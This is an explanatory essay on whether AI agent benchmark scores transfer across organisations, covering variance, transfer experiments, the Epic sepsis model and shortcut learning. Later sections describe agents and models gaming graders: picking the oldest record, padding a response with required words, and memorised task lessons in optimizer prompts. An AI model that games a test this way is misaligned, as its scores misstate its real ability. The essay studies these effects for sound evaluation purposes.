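Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that the 95% in such intervals is an average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, so any single published interval may cover much more or much less than 95% of future cases. They also found that Higgins and colleagues' formula does not achieve this 95% average when there are few studies. The underlying difficulty is that four scores give only a very rough estimate of how much organisations vary. The estimated standard deviation is 14.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to more than 50.

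### More organisations or more tasks

The variance of the average score has two parts. With k organisations and m tasks from each,

variance = (between-organisation variance ÷ k) + (within-organisation variance ÷ km)

Extra tasks from the same organisations reduce only the second part. The builder can put in the estimates above, 180 and 2,346, to compare possible designs:

| Organisations | Tasks from each | Total tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
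|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 7.1 | ±22.7 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6.7 | ±21.5 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 5.3 | ±12.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 3.9 | ±8.1 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.2 | ±6.5 |

Spreading the original 400 tasks over eight organisations instead of four narrows the margin by ten points, compared with about one point for writing 3,600 more tasks at the original four.

However, recruiting organisations is expensive, while adding tasks can be cheap once an organisation has agreed to take part. Medical researchers face the same trade-off. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* reports on a survey in Vermont and nearby areas that collected laboratory data from about 121 patients at each practice, because adding another patient cost little. Interviews cost more, so the researchers interviewed a random sample of about 14 or 15 patients at each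 practice.

A standard result in survey sampling gives the best number of tasks for a fixed budget:

m = √[(cost of an organisation ÷ cost of a task) × (within variance ÷ between variance)]

If recruiting an organisation costs as much as writing 50 tasks, the best number of tasks per organisation is about 25. For the cost of collecting 100 tasks from each of four organisations, the builder could have collected 25 from each of eight. The margin of error would fall from 23 points to about 14, even with half as many tasks in total.

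Testing more organisations improves the estimate of the average pass rate much more than it improves the prediction for a single new organisation. Even if the builder tested thousands and knew the average exactly, pass rates would still have a standard deviation of 13.4 points across organisations, and 95% would lie between roughly 29% and 81%. To narrow that range, the builder would have to find out why the agent does better in some organisations than others, for instance by comparing organisations with different approval rules.

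The calculation changes if the claim is about a small, fixed group. If a company has five subsidiaries and the benchmark covers four, only one is unknown, so the between-organisation part of the variance shrinks to a fifth. Qiu found that omitting this adjustment, called the finite-population correction, made predictions for SWE-bench wrong by 25% to 35%, because its tasks come from so few projects.

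Between-organisation variance cannot be estimated from one organisation's results, because the formula for sample variance divides by the number of organisations minus one, which is zero. The 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany can show how precisely a score describes work at its imaginary start-up, but not how much the score would change at another company. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single project, resampling by project gave intervals that never contained the overall score. Qiu's remedy is to use an estimate of the variation from earlier results on other projects. A benchmark builder with one organisation could likewise use a value from another workflow benchmark, but that value would be an assumption and could be badly wrong.

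### Splitting the variance further

Scores vary with the harness, the choice of tasks and chance differences between runs, as well as with the organisation. Generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, provides a way to estimate how much each source contributes. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which puts all error into one term. An analyst first decides what the test should compare, such as agents, and which conditions should not affect the comparison, such as the organisation. The analyst can then use the estimates to predict how reliable the comparison would be with more organisations, harnesses, tasks or runs.

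For ranking agents by their scores at several organisations, reliability takes this form:

reliability = A ÷ (A + B/k + C/km)

A is the variance in average ability between agents. B is the variance from agents doing unusually well or badly at particular organisations, and C is the remaining variation between tasks. If the number of organisations, k, stays at four, even an unlimited number of tasks removes only C, and reliability can't rise above A ÷ (A + B/4).

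In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 22 agent benchmarks, with benchmarks and harnesses as the conditions. On the nine benchmarks they analysed individually, rankings of complete systems (each a model in a particular harness) had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the models alone had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84, because changing the harness could change which model ranked higher. An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the models' reliability by at most 0.10, but spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks raised their projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

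Hardy and colleagues did not study organisations, so a builder cannot use their figures to decide how many to recruit. But the same algebra applies, and it gives the same reason for preferring breadth. These estimates need plenty of data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used the method to test whether models keep their safety rankings across four harnesses and four benchmarks. With only five models, it estimated a reliability of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

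### Leaving out one organisation at a time

The calculations so far assume that nobody has tuned the agent to the four organisations' tasks. If a developer has, the agent will probably score better there than at a new organisation. Widening the interval would not correct this, because the interval would still be centred on an inflated average.

Leave-one-organisation-out testing shows how a system scores on organisations it wasn't tuned on. The developer tunes the system using three organisations, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this from the untuned system until each organisation has been the test once. If the developer picks the best of ten prompts by looking at all four scores, no organisation has been left out, because all four have influenced the choice of prompt.

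Suppose the developer tunes the invoice agent on some tasks from all four organisations, and its score on held-out tasks from the same four rises from 55% to 80%. In the leave-one-out test, it scores 66%, 55%, 74% and 45%, an average of 60%. Only about five points of the 25-point gain carry over to an organisation left out of the tuning. This estimate may be slightly low, since each version was tuned on three organisations instead of four.

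A simpler check with a similar name tests whether any single part of a benchmark determines the overall score. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents imitate the participants in human experiments, dropped each study in turn and recalculated the overall score. It stayed between 0.160 and 0.195, so no single study determined the result. Dropping each organisation in turn from the agent's original invoice scores gives averages between 50% and 60%. Because the agent is not retuned each time, this cannot show what it learned from each organisation.

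Leaving out an organisation also fails if the others contain the same material. Qiu split GSM-Symbolic's templates into two sets within each difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions used for one set had also been used for the other, at a different level. Two organisations that use the same accounting consultant's procedures could cause the same problem. The test would also have missed the agent that always picked the oldest record, because that rule worked at all four organisations.

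### Comparing two systems

A benchmark may show that one agent is better than another even if it can't establish how good either one is. The tuned invoice agent's average of 60% has an interval from about 40% to 80%, which overlaps almost completely with the original agent's. But on the same tasks, the tuned agent scored 4, 7, 3 and 6 points higher than the original at the four organisations. These gains average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the 95% interval for the average gain runs from about 2 to 8 points. This interval is approximate because the four tuned versions shared much of their tuning material.

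The comparison is more precise because the fourth organisation is difficult for both agents, and its difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller recommends analysing the differences question by question whenever two models answer the same questions, and gives a clustered version of this analysis for questions in groups. For the same reason, *Who Gets Named* applied no design effect when comparing models that had all answered the same prompts. Grouping by prompt made those comparisons more precise, and the usual correction would have made them look less precise.

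Pairing helps much less if the two agents have different strengths. If the gains had been 15, −5, 12 and −2 points, they would still have averaged 5, but the interval would have run from −11 to 21. The buyer would have no good reason to expect an improvement at her own office.

### When organisations are not a random sample

All these intervals assume that the four organisations are a random sample of the population the claim covers. But organisations that agree to share their procedures may have tidier records or clearer policies than most. If so, the average score is biased, and adding more organisations of the same kind will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

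Higgins and colleagues face a similar objection in medicine, where researchers design each study in light of earlier ones rather than sampling studies from a pool. They argue that the analysis can rest instead on a judgement of exchangeability. For the invoice agent, this means expecting, before seeing any results, that pass rates at different organisations will be similar but not identical, with no reason to predict which will be higher or lower.

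A company of similar size, with similar approval rules and the same accounting software, might reasonably accept the judgement. But the fifth organisation has a specific reason to expect a lower score, because the benchmark has no tasks in which a supplier has changed banks. Even the interval from 4% to 100% could be too optimistic for it.

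## What experiments show about transfer between workplaces

The builder of the invented invoice benchmark could predict very little about a fifth organisation from four scores. Transfer experiments, in which researchers train a model in one environment and test it in others, offer another kind of evidence. If skill usually carries over, a buyer has less reason to worry that a benchmark was built from only a few organisations' workflows. So far the experiments have used simulated companies, online shops and games, and the results range from gains on every outside test to the loss of more than half the original score.

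### Training in one simulated company

CoreCraft imitates the customer support department of an online shop for computer parts. An agent has 23 tools for looking up and changing orders, warranties and other records. Some of the records are incomplete or contradictory. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used CoreCraft to train GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters. They work at Surge AI, which built CoreCraft.

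The researchers split the tasks at random, with 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. The model made 16 attempts at each training task, and a second language model graded the final answers against criteria written by experts. Reinforcement learning then made the actions in the better attempts more likely. After one pass through the training tasks, the researchers tested the model on the 150 test tasks and on benchmarks from other groups.

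In August the team described a second experiment in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). They first trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, at 363 office tasks with spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. Qwen3.5 then practised the same tasks by reinforcement learning. The scores, in per cent, changed as follows:

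| Test | What it involves | GLM 4.6, trained in CoreCraft | Qwen3.5, trained on office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | The training environment | 25.4 → 36.8 | 10.0 → 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | 108 long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8 → 25.6 | 22.2 → 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service conversations | 68.7 → 76.1 (retail only) | 54.8 → 60.1 |
| BFCL | Writing correct software commands | 91.0 → 95.5 (several at once), 91.5 → 93.5 (one at a time) | 55.7 → 59.2 (version 4) |
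| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in software projects | Not tested | 20.5 → 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | Not tested | 44.9 → 47.7 |

Every outside score rose. This is better evidence of general skill than a rise on the held-out tasks, which share the training environment's tool definitions, grader and templates. Mehta and colleagues therefore treat the held-out result in the August paper only as a check that the training worked.

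Some of what the models learned would plausibly help in any office. When GLM 4.6 had to find orders placed within 30 days of a support ticket, it handled dates inconsistently before training but compared them explicitly afterwards. After training, it also solved 19 of the 108 Toolathlon tasks on all three attempts, up from 10. Qwen3.5 ran a formal test in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts after training, up from 37.5%, although none of its training tasks involved software engineering.

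It is much less clear which part of the training was responsible. Mehta and colleagues credit CoreCraft's realism, the variety of its tasks and the experts' criteria, but they did not train in any other environment for comparison, so a cruder simulation might have done as well. They also say the gains on Toolathlon were broadest in categories whose tasks are structured like CoreCraft's. Readers cannot check this, because the paper gives scores by category only for the trained model.

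In the August experiment, Qwen3.5 may have picked up good habits by imitating Kimi K2.6 rather than from the environment. The reward also let a low-scoring attempt receive up to 0.40 out of 1 for calling several tools and finishing normally. A model that used to give up early can raise its score just by finishing more often. The team reused some of Toolathlon's tool descriptions and the software behind them, and the largest of the five outside gains was on Toolathlon. Each experiment trained one model once, so nobody knows how much the gains would vary if the training were repeated.

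### The same training can help in one place and hurt in another

Other researchers have tested many more pairs of environments, with much smaller models. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested each of them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft is a game about making items in Minecraft, ALFWorld is a simulated household, and BabyAI is a grid world. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the changes in percentage points were:

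| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Transfer depended heavily on the target environment. Training anywhere improved scores on TextCraft and BabyAI, which require little background knowledge, but training elsewhere hardly changed scores on SearchQA. Two of the four models trained elsewhere got worse at ALFWorld. It responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent with the wrong habits gets no information about how to correct them.

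Training on SearchQA greatly improved the model's WebShop score because the model learned to search for the key details, whereas the untrained model tended to paste its entire instruction into the shop's search box. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6% to about 10%. Xi and colleagues think this happened because the agent had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step. That can't be the complete explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter model improved from 15.3% to 28.4% on WebShop after the same training.

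In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training a model in one environment usually lowered its scores in others. Starting from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they trained the model in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory), then tested it in the environments where it had not trained. Scores in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points, but 16 of the 18 scores elsewhere fell.

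Both studies use WebShop and ALFWorld, but their results conflict. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model by 6 points, but lowered Liu and colleagues' scores by 8 points from one starting version and 19 from the other. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues' models had already been trained on WebShop. Llama initially scored close to zero there, so the researchers trained it briefly to reach 34% before the experiment, and its score later fell partly because it lost some of what it had just learned. Whether training in one environment helps or harms an agent's performance in another therefore depends on the agent's earlier training as well as on the two environments.

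In about half of the training attempts, Liu and colleagues also added details irrelevant to the goal, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor displaying a random shopping page. The correct actions stayed the same. Compared with ordinary training, this raised 11 of 15 scores in other environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. For example, a model trained in WebShop scored 25.8% on ALFWorld when its training included the added details and 17.0% when it did not.

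That example is the only one of the 15 in which the model finished above its score before training, so the added details mostly just made the drop in score smaller. Liu and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 42.5%, but the success rates in the same table imply about 30% for that case. This is still one of the few experiments that changed only one feature of an environment, and it suggests that some practice at ignoring clutter carries over to environments with different clutter.

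Liu and colleagues' results also count against realism as the main cause of transfer. Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, yet training in it lowered scores in other environments less than training in ALFWorld's household did. They found that training did less harm in environments that gave the agent more to read and required longer plans. They acknowledge that four environments are too few to settle the matter.

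### New combinations of familiar software

A new employer may well use software that an agent already knows, but connected in a different way. Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *CrossEnv*. They generated simulated services, such as flight booking and restaurant reservation, and wrote tasks that require several of them. For example, an agent might have to book a table near the hotel for a time after the flight lands. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 2,954 tasks, most involving more than one service, then tested them on combinations of services seen in training and on new combinations of the same services.

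The model with 8 billion parameters gained 28 points on the familiar combinations and 16 on the new ones. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 30 and 24 points, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained 6.7 and 5.3. If the two sets of tasks were equally difficult, between 57% and 80% of the gain carried over to new combinations, a far larger share than Xi and colleagues found between unrelated environments.

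Yu and colleagues also compared two kinds of further training from the same starting point, an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 16.9% on Claw-Eval, an outside test of general assistant work. Training on one service at a time lowered the score to 15.4%, while training on combinations of services raised it to 20.0%. Practice at using one system's output in another therefore seems to have some benefit outside the training environment. But on τ²-Bench, the model trained on combinations scored 11.5%, the same as before any training.

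The combination test used only services familiar to the models, and Yu and colleagues say that their results do not establish reliable performance in entirely new ones. For the hypothetical invoice agent, the closest parallel would be an office that uses familiar accounting and email software in an unfamiliar arrangement. An office with different approval rules would be a harder test.

### A prediction model at real hospitals

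Evidence from real organisations comes from an older statistical model, not an agent or a language model. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, based on three sites. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the figure at Michigan Medicine, a hospital system that had not helped build the model. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between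 December 2018 and October 2019.

The AUC at Michigan was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. A different threshold would have changed the numbers of missed cases and alerts, but not the AUC.

Local practice helps explain the result. Epic had included every case that hospitals billed as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing differs between hospitals and between services. Epic also defined the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The decoys' creation dates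 caused a similar problem in the invented invoice benchmark.

The Michigan researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to official US criteria and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The drop to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new hospital and a stricter test, and cannot all be attributed to poor transfer. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

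Comparing hospitals within one study gives a better idea of how much location matters. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues examined the model at nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so none reached the bottom of Epic's range. The two lowest came from the hospitals with the highest rates of sepsis, about 12%. The differences are an unusually clear example of variation between organisations, because each hospital had so many patients that chance could hardly have moved its result by more than 0.02.

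Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined these nine results with two from Michigan and obtained an AUC of 0.65. They also found that Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed almost as well as Epic had reported, with a combined AUC of 0.79 against Epic's 0.80. One possible reason is that hospitals record deaths and transfers more uniformly than they record sepsis.

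In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which each hospital can refit to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same four systems. All four had refitted the model, so the study cannot show how well it would work at a hospital that used it unchanged.

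Even after refitting, the hospitals could not all use the same alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, but Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. The new version also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run one, so the researchers had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory.

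### What separates the successes from the failures

Shared tools are the most consistent feature of the successful transfers. SearchQA and WebShop both reward good search queries, CrossEnv's new combinations used services from the training tasks, and the August experiment borrowed tools from Toolathlon. Shared tools may not be essential, since Qwen3.5 improved on SWE-Bench Pro without training on software-engineering tasks. But its training did include command-line work, so the benchmark was not entirely unfamiliar.

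Differences in rules and conventions account for several of the failures. An agent can rely on a list of valid actions in BabyAI but not in WebShop. Epic's data treated a clinician's order for antibiotics as marking the start of sepsis, unlike the Michigan researchers' data. These problems can arise even when the software and the job look the same, so they are the greater worry for a workflow benchmark.

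Gains were nearly always larger in the training environment than outside it, but scores in other environments did not reliably improve more when those environments resembled it more closely. Yu and colleagues found that tasks worded more like the training tasks did not consistently show larger gains. Training on Sokoban also lowered scores less than training on ALFWorld did, even in SciWorld, where the tasks resemble ALFWorld's.

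Model size complicates all these comparisons. The two experiments in which every outside score rose trained models with more than 100 billion parameters on office work. The studies in which many outside scores fell trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly in games and simulated households. Larger models may transfer better, or office work may be better training for other office work. Nobody has tested this by training models of both sizes in the same environments.

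None of these studies trained an agent on a workflow at some companies and tested it on the same workflow at others. The outside benchmarks differed from the training environments in software, tasks, rules and graders all at once, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of moving to a new organisation. The sepsis studies come closest because they followed one model doing one job at many real hospitals, but that model only produces a risk score and does not carry out a procedure.

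Invoice handling still lacks a leave-one-organisation-out test across companies that use the same accounting software but have different approval rules and ways of recording a supplier's new bank account. Until someone runs one, a gain on a test such as Toolathlon is a fair reason to expect an agent to operate the fifth organisation's software competently, but a much weaker reason to expect it to choose the right supplier record.

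## How systems learn a benchmark's distractors instead of the task

An agent with good general office habits can still choose the wrong supplier record if tuning has taught it a false rule for spotting wrong records. Tuning on the invented invoice benchmark would teach such a rule, because its builder originally made decoys in a way that always left the right record as the oldest. The grader checks only which record the agent used, so an agent that picks the oldest record scores as well as one that checks the invoice.

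A system will usually learn the shortcut because it is easier than the task. Suppose an agent does the task as intended by reading the invoice, comparing the tax number, comparing the bank account and applying the policy, and gets each step right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will pass 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the tasks. An agent that just picks the oldest record will pass all of them. Tuning for a higher score therefore pushes the system away from the skill the builder wanted to measure.

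A distractor pattern can also raise a score without fully revealing the answer. If the dates exposed only two of the four decoys in each task, an agent that ignored those two and guessed among the rest would pass 33% of the tasks instead of 20%. Such a gain is harder to notice than a perfect score because it looks like ordinary progress.

### Training, harness edits and developers' choices

In reinforcement learning, an invoice agent that starts by guessing will find the right record in about a fifth of its attempts. The right record is always the oldest, so on every task the reward for finding it strengthens the habit of picking the oldest record. But the reward strengthens comparing bank accounts only when the agent happens to compare them and then picks the right record.

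Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples of good work, may be even more prone to shortcuts than reinforcement learning. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compared the two methods in agents that use software tools, then changed the tools' names or made them misleading. The longer the fine-tuned model had trained, the more often it called the wrong tool. The model trained by reinforcement learning also got worse, but less so. The paper's explanation is that penalties for wrong calls force an agent to read what a tool does instead of trusting its name. Penalties can only help in this way if the shortcut sometimes fails, and in the invoice benchmark picking the oldest record is never penalised.

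A developer can also put the rule into the harness. Some developers use an optimizer, a program in which a language model reads the agent's runs and rewrites the agent's prompt or code. After reading failures on the invoice benchmark, an optimizer might well add "if several records look alike, use the one created first", which sounds like a sensible accounting rule.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, ran three optimizers on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. One of them, GEPA, expanded the agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103, organising the new text as lessons named after individual tasks. The agent's pass rate on those tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a set of 22 tasks that included the original 12, it scored 54.5%, slightly below the untuned agent's 56.8%. These totals imply that the tuned agent passed 35% of the ten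 new tasks and the untuned agent 50%. Another optimizer, Meta Harness, made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished. Its agent gained less than GEPA's on the original tasks but did much better on the new ones.

These differences are based on very few attempts. Each agent attempted each task twice, so GEPA's gain on the original tasks was two attempts out of 24, and its loss on the new ones was three out of 20. The researchers also work for RELAI, whose own optimizer performed best. GEPA's prompt is stronger evidence, because the researchers found details in it that appeared to come directly from particular tasks. Such details are closer to memorised tasks than to a distractor pattern, but the same process could pick up either.

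Developers can even select for a shortcut that nobody has written down. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the invoice agent and keeps the one with the highest score. If one version happens to sort supplier records by creation date and take the first plausible match, it will score highest, and the developer may attribute the score to some other change.

Repeatedly choosing the best-scoring version also inflates scores through luck, which is a separate problem. If all 20 versions had a true pass rate of 55%, and their results on the 400 tasks were independent, the best of them would score about 60% by chance. In practice this often does little harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed automated searches for good training settings and found that in about 60% of them, optimising the validation score had not led to a worse choice for new data. A fresh set of tasks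 would bring the lucky agent's score back to about 55%, but it would not expose the agent that sorts by date.

### A misleading sentence at the end of the passage

The clearest experiment on learned distractors is in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which tested whether models understood the paragraphs in SQuAD or just looked for a sentence that shared words with the question. SQuAD is a popular reading comprehension test with 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer to each question is a phrase in its paragraph.

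The AddSent procedure adds a distractor sentence to the end of a paragraph. It starts from the question, for example "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", and replaces some words with opposites or close relatives, so that ABC becomes NBC and domestic becomes foreign. It then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, which has one answer for each of 26 types. About 50 rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, in this case "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers then correct the grammar and remove any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

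Jia and Liang tested 16 published models, using for each question whichever approved sentence lowered the score most. The models' average F1 score fell from 75 to 36. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far the words in an answer overlap with those in the right one. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because of ordinary mistakes. They scored 89.2 when given one randomly chosen sentence instead of the worst of several.

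The obvious remedy was to let a model practise. Jia and Liang retrained a model called BiDAF from scratch on the original data plus paragraphs with AddSent distractors, leaving out only the workers' corrections:

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained with distractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end, usual fake answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the front, other fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

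When the distractor was in its usual place at the end of the paragraph, retraining seemed to have almost fixed the problem. The model had not trained on the test paragraphs, so a developer using an ordinary held-out test would have reported a gain of 35.6 points. Jia and Liang then moved the distractor to the start and changed the fake answers, for example replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage" when the answer was a person. The gain fell to 4.9 points. They inferred that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

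Language models can learn similar shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to resist malicious instructions made it increasingly neglect the later parts of a prompt, even when the whole prompt was harmless.

### Varying the recipe

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, kept AddSent's method of rewording the question but removed both giveaways. Their version, AddSentDiverse, puts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and draws the fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type. They used a stronger model built on BiDAF, and paragraphs with distractors made up a fifth of its training data. The model's scores depended on which distractors it had trained with:

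| Test | None | AddSent | AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| Distractor at the end | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Distractor at the front | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| Distractor at the front, other fake answers | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

The model trained on AddSent did best on AddSent's own test, which puts the distractor at the end of the passage. Anyone choosing a model by that test would have picked this one, even though its score fell by 30 points after a superficial change to the test.

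Most of the failure came from the distractor's position. Moving it to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1.

Random placement works because the model can't use position to identify the distractor. Under AddSent, the last sentence of every altered training paragraph is a distractor, so ignoring it always helps. When the distractor can be anywhere, a model that ignores the last sentence will sometimes miss the right answer and be penalised in training. Similarly, if "Chicago" is the fake answer in one paragraph and the right answer in another, always rejecting it doesn't help. The model has to compare the meaning of the sentence with that of the question. The invoice benchmark needs the same fix. If the builder assigns creation dates at random, picking the oldest of the five records will be right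 in 20% of tasks, which is no better than guessing.

However, a regularity in the distractors does harm only if a system can recognise it more easily than it can do the task. Wang and Bansal also trained a model with distractors only in the middle of the paragraph. It still scored 74.74 when the distractor was at the end and 74.33 when it was at the front. One likely reason is that paragraphs vary in length, which makes the middle sentence harder to pick out than the first or last.

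After varied training, the model still scored 6.5 points lower with AddSent's distractors than on ordinary paragraphs, partly because its representations of words did not capture opposites well. Wang and Bansal added a signal marking synonyms and antonyms, which raised its score on AddSent's test to 78.91. They conclude that this signal helps only a model that has also trained on distractors, but it added about two points on AddSent's test whether or not the model had trained on them. A third of the remaining mistakes were answers taken from the distractor, mainly where AddSent had swapped one name for another or had mistakenly produced a sentence that answered the question.

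A larger gap in the evidence is that every distractor in these tests is a single inserted sentence that rewords the question. Wang and Bansal varied the two features that Jia and Liang had already shown to matter, then tested their model on changes to the same two features. The score of 77.06 is good evidence that the model no longer relied on position or on a list of fake answers, but much weaker evidence about how it handles other kinds of distractor, such as an outdated paragraph that gives the right answer for the wrong year.

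*AgentRobustBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with agents that use tools. Its training varied what the agents read, their actions and their rewards, but deliberately left out problems that arise while a tool is running. The training still closed 27% of the performance gap those problems caused. In mathematics, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that practice with difficult irrelevant material, combined with further general training, made models more robust even on problems unlike those they had practised. Practice with distractors can therefore help beyond the cases practised, though most of the gap in *AgentRobustBench* remained.

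Some developers now vary the distractors in their training data from the start. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training examples with one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data. The correct output stays the same throughout, so a model that relies on an instruction's position or phrasing will make mistakes that training can correct.

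### Constraint templates and document layouts

Language models can also learn the patterns of a test that has no distractors. IFEval measures whether a model obeys precise instructions that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. All its instructions come from 25 templates. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test that combines 58 new constraints with unpublished user prompts. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50 on IFBench.

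Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's templates. Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation, because they also chose constraints to be challenging. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than writing in lower case, even for a model trained on neither.

Their training experiments are more convincing because the test stays the same. They trained some models on IFEval's templates with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of the test's 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did about as well as those trained on the test's range alone, and often better. The models had apparently learned something about the particular numbers as well as how to follow the instruction.

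More varied constraints helped too. Training on IFEval's templates and 29 new constraints raised one version of Tülu from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, none of whose constraints were in the training data. But Pyatkin and colleagues found a shortcut that variety could not remove, because the reward depended only on whether the response met the constraints, not on whether it answered the question. When one heavily trained model had to solve a problem about a flower shop's profits and include certain words in its response, it printed the words over and over.

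Workflow benchmarks can also rely on a few templates. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether an agent notices that it lacks permission to see documents that matter. Its 72 tasks cover three settings: a company acquisition, a compliance audit and a security incident. Each setting has six templates, each with four variants. Every task contains the same six kinds of document, including one with the hidden evidence. In one acquisition task, the visible papers support going ahead with caution, but a restricted memo reveals an uninsured liability that should block the deal. A good agent will report that it has not seen the liability annex.

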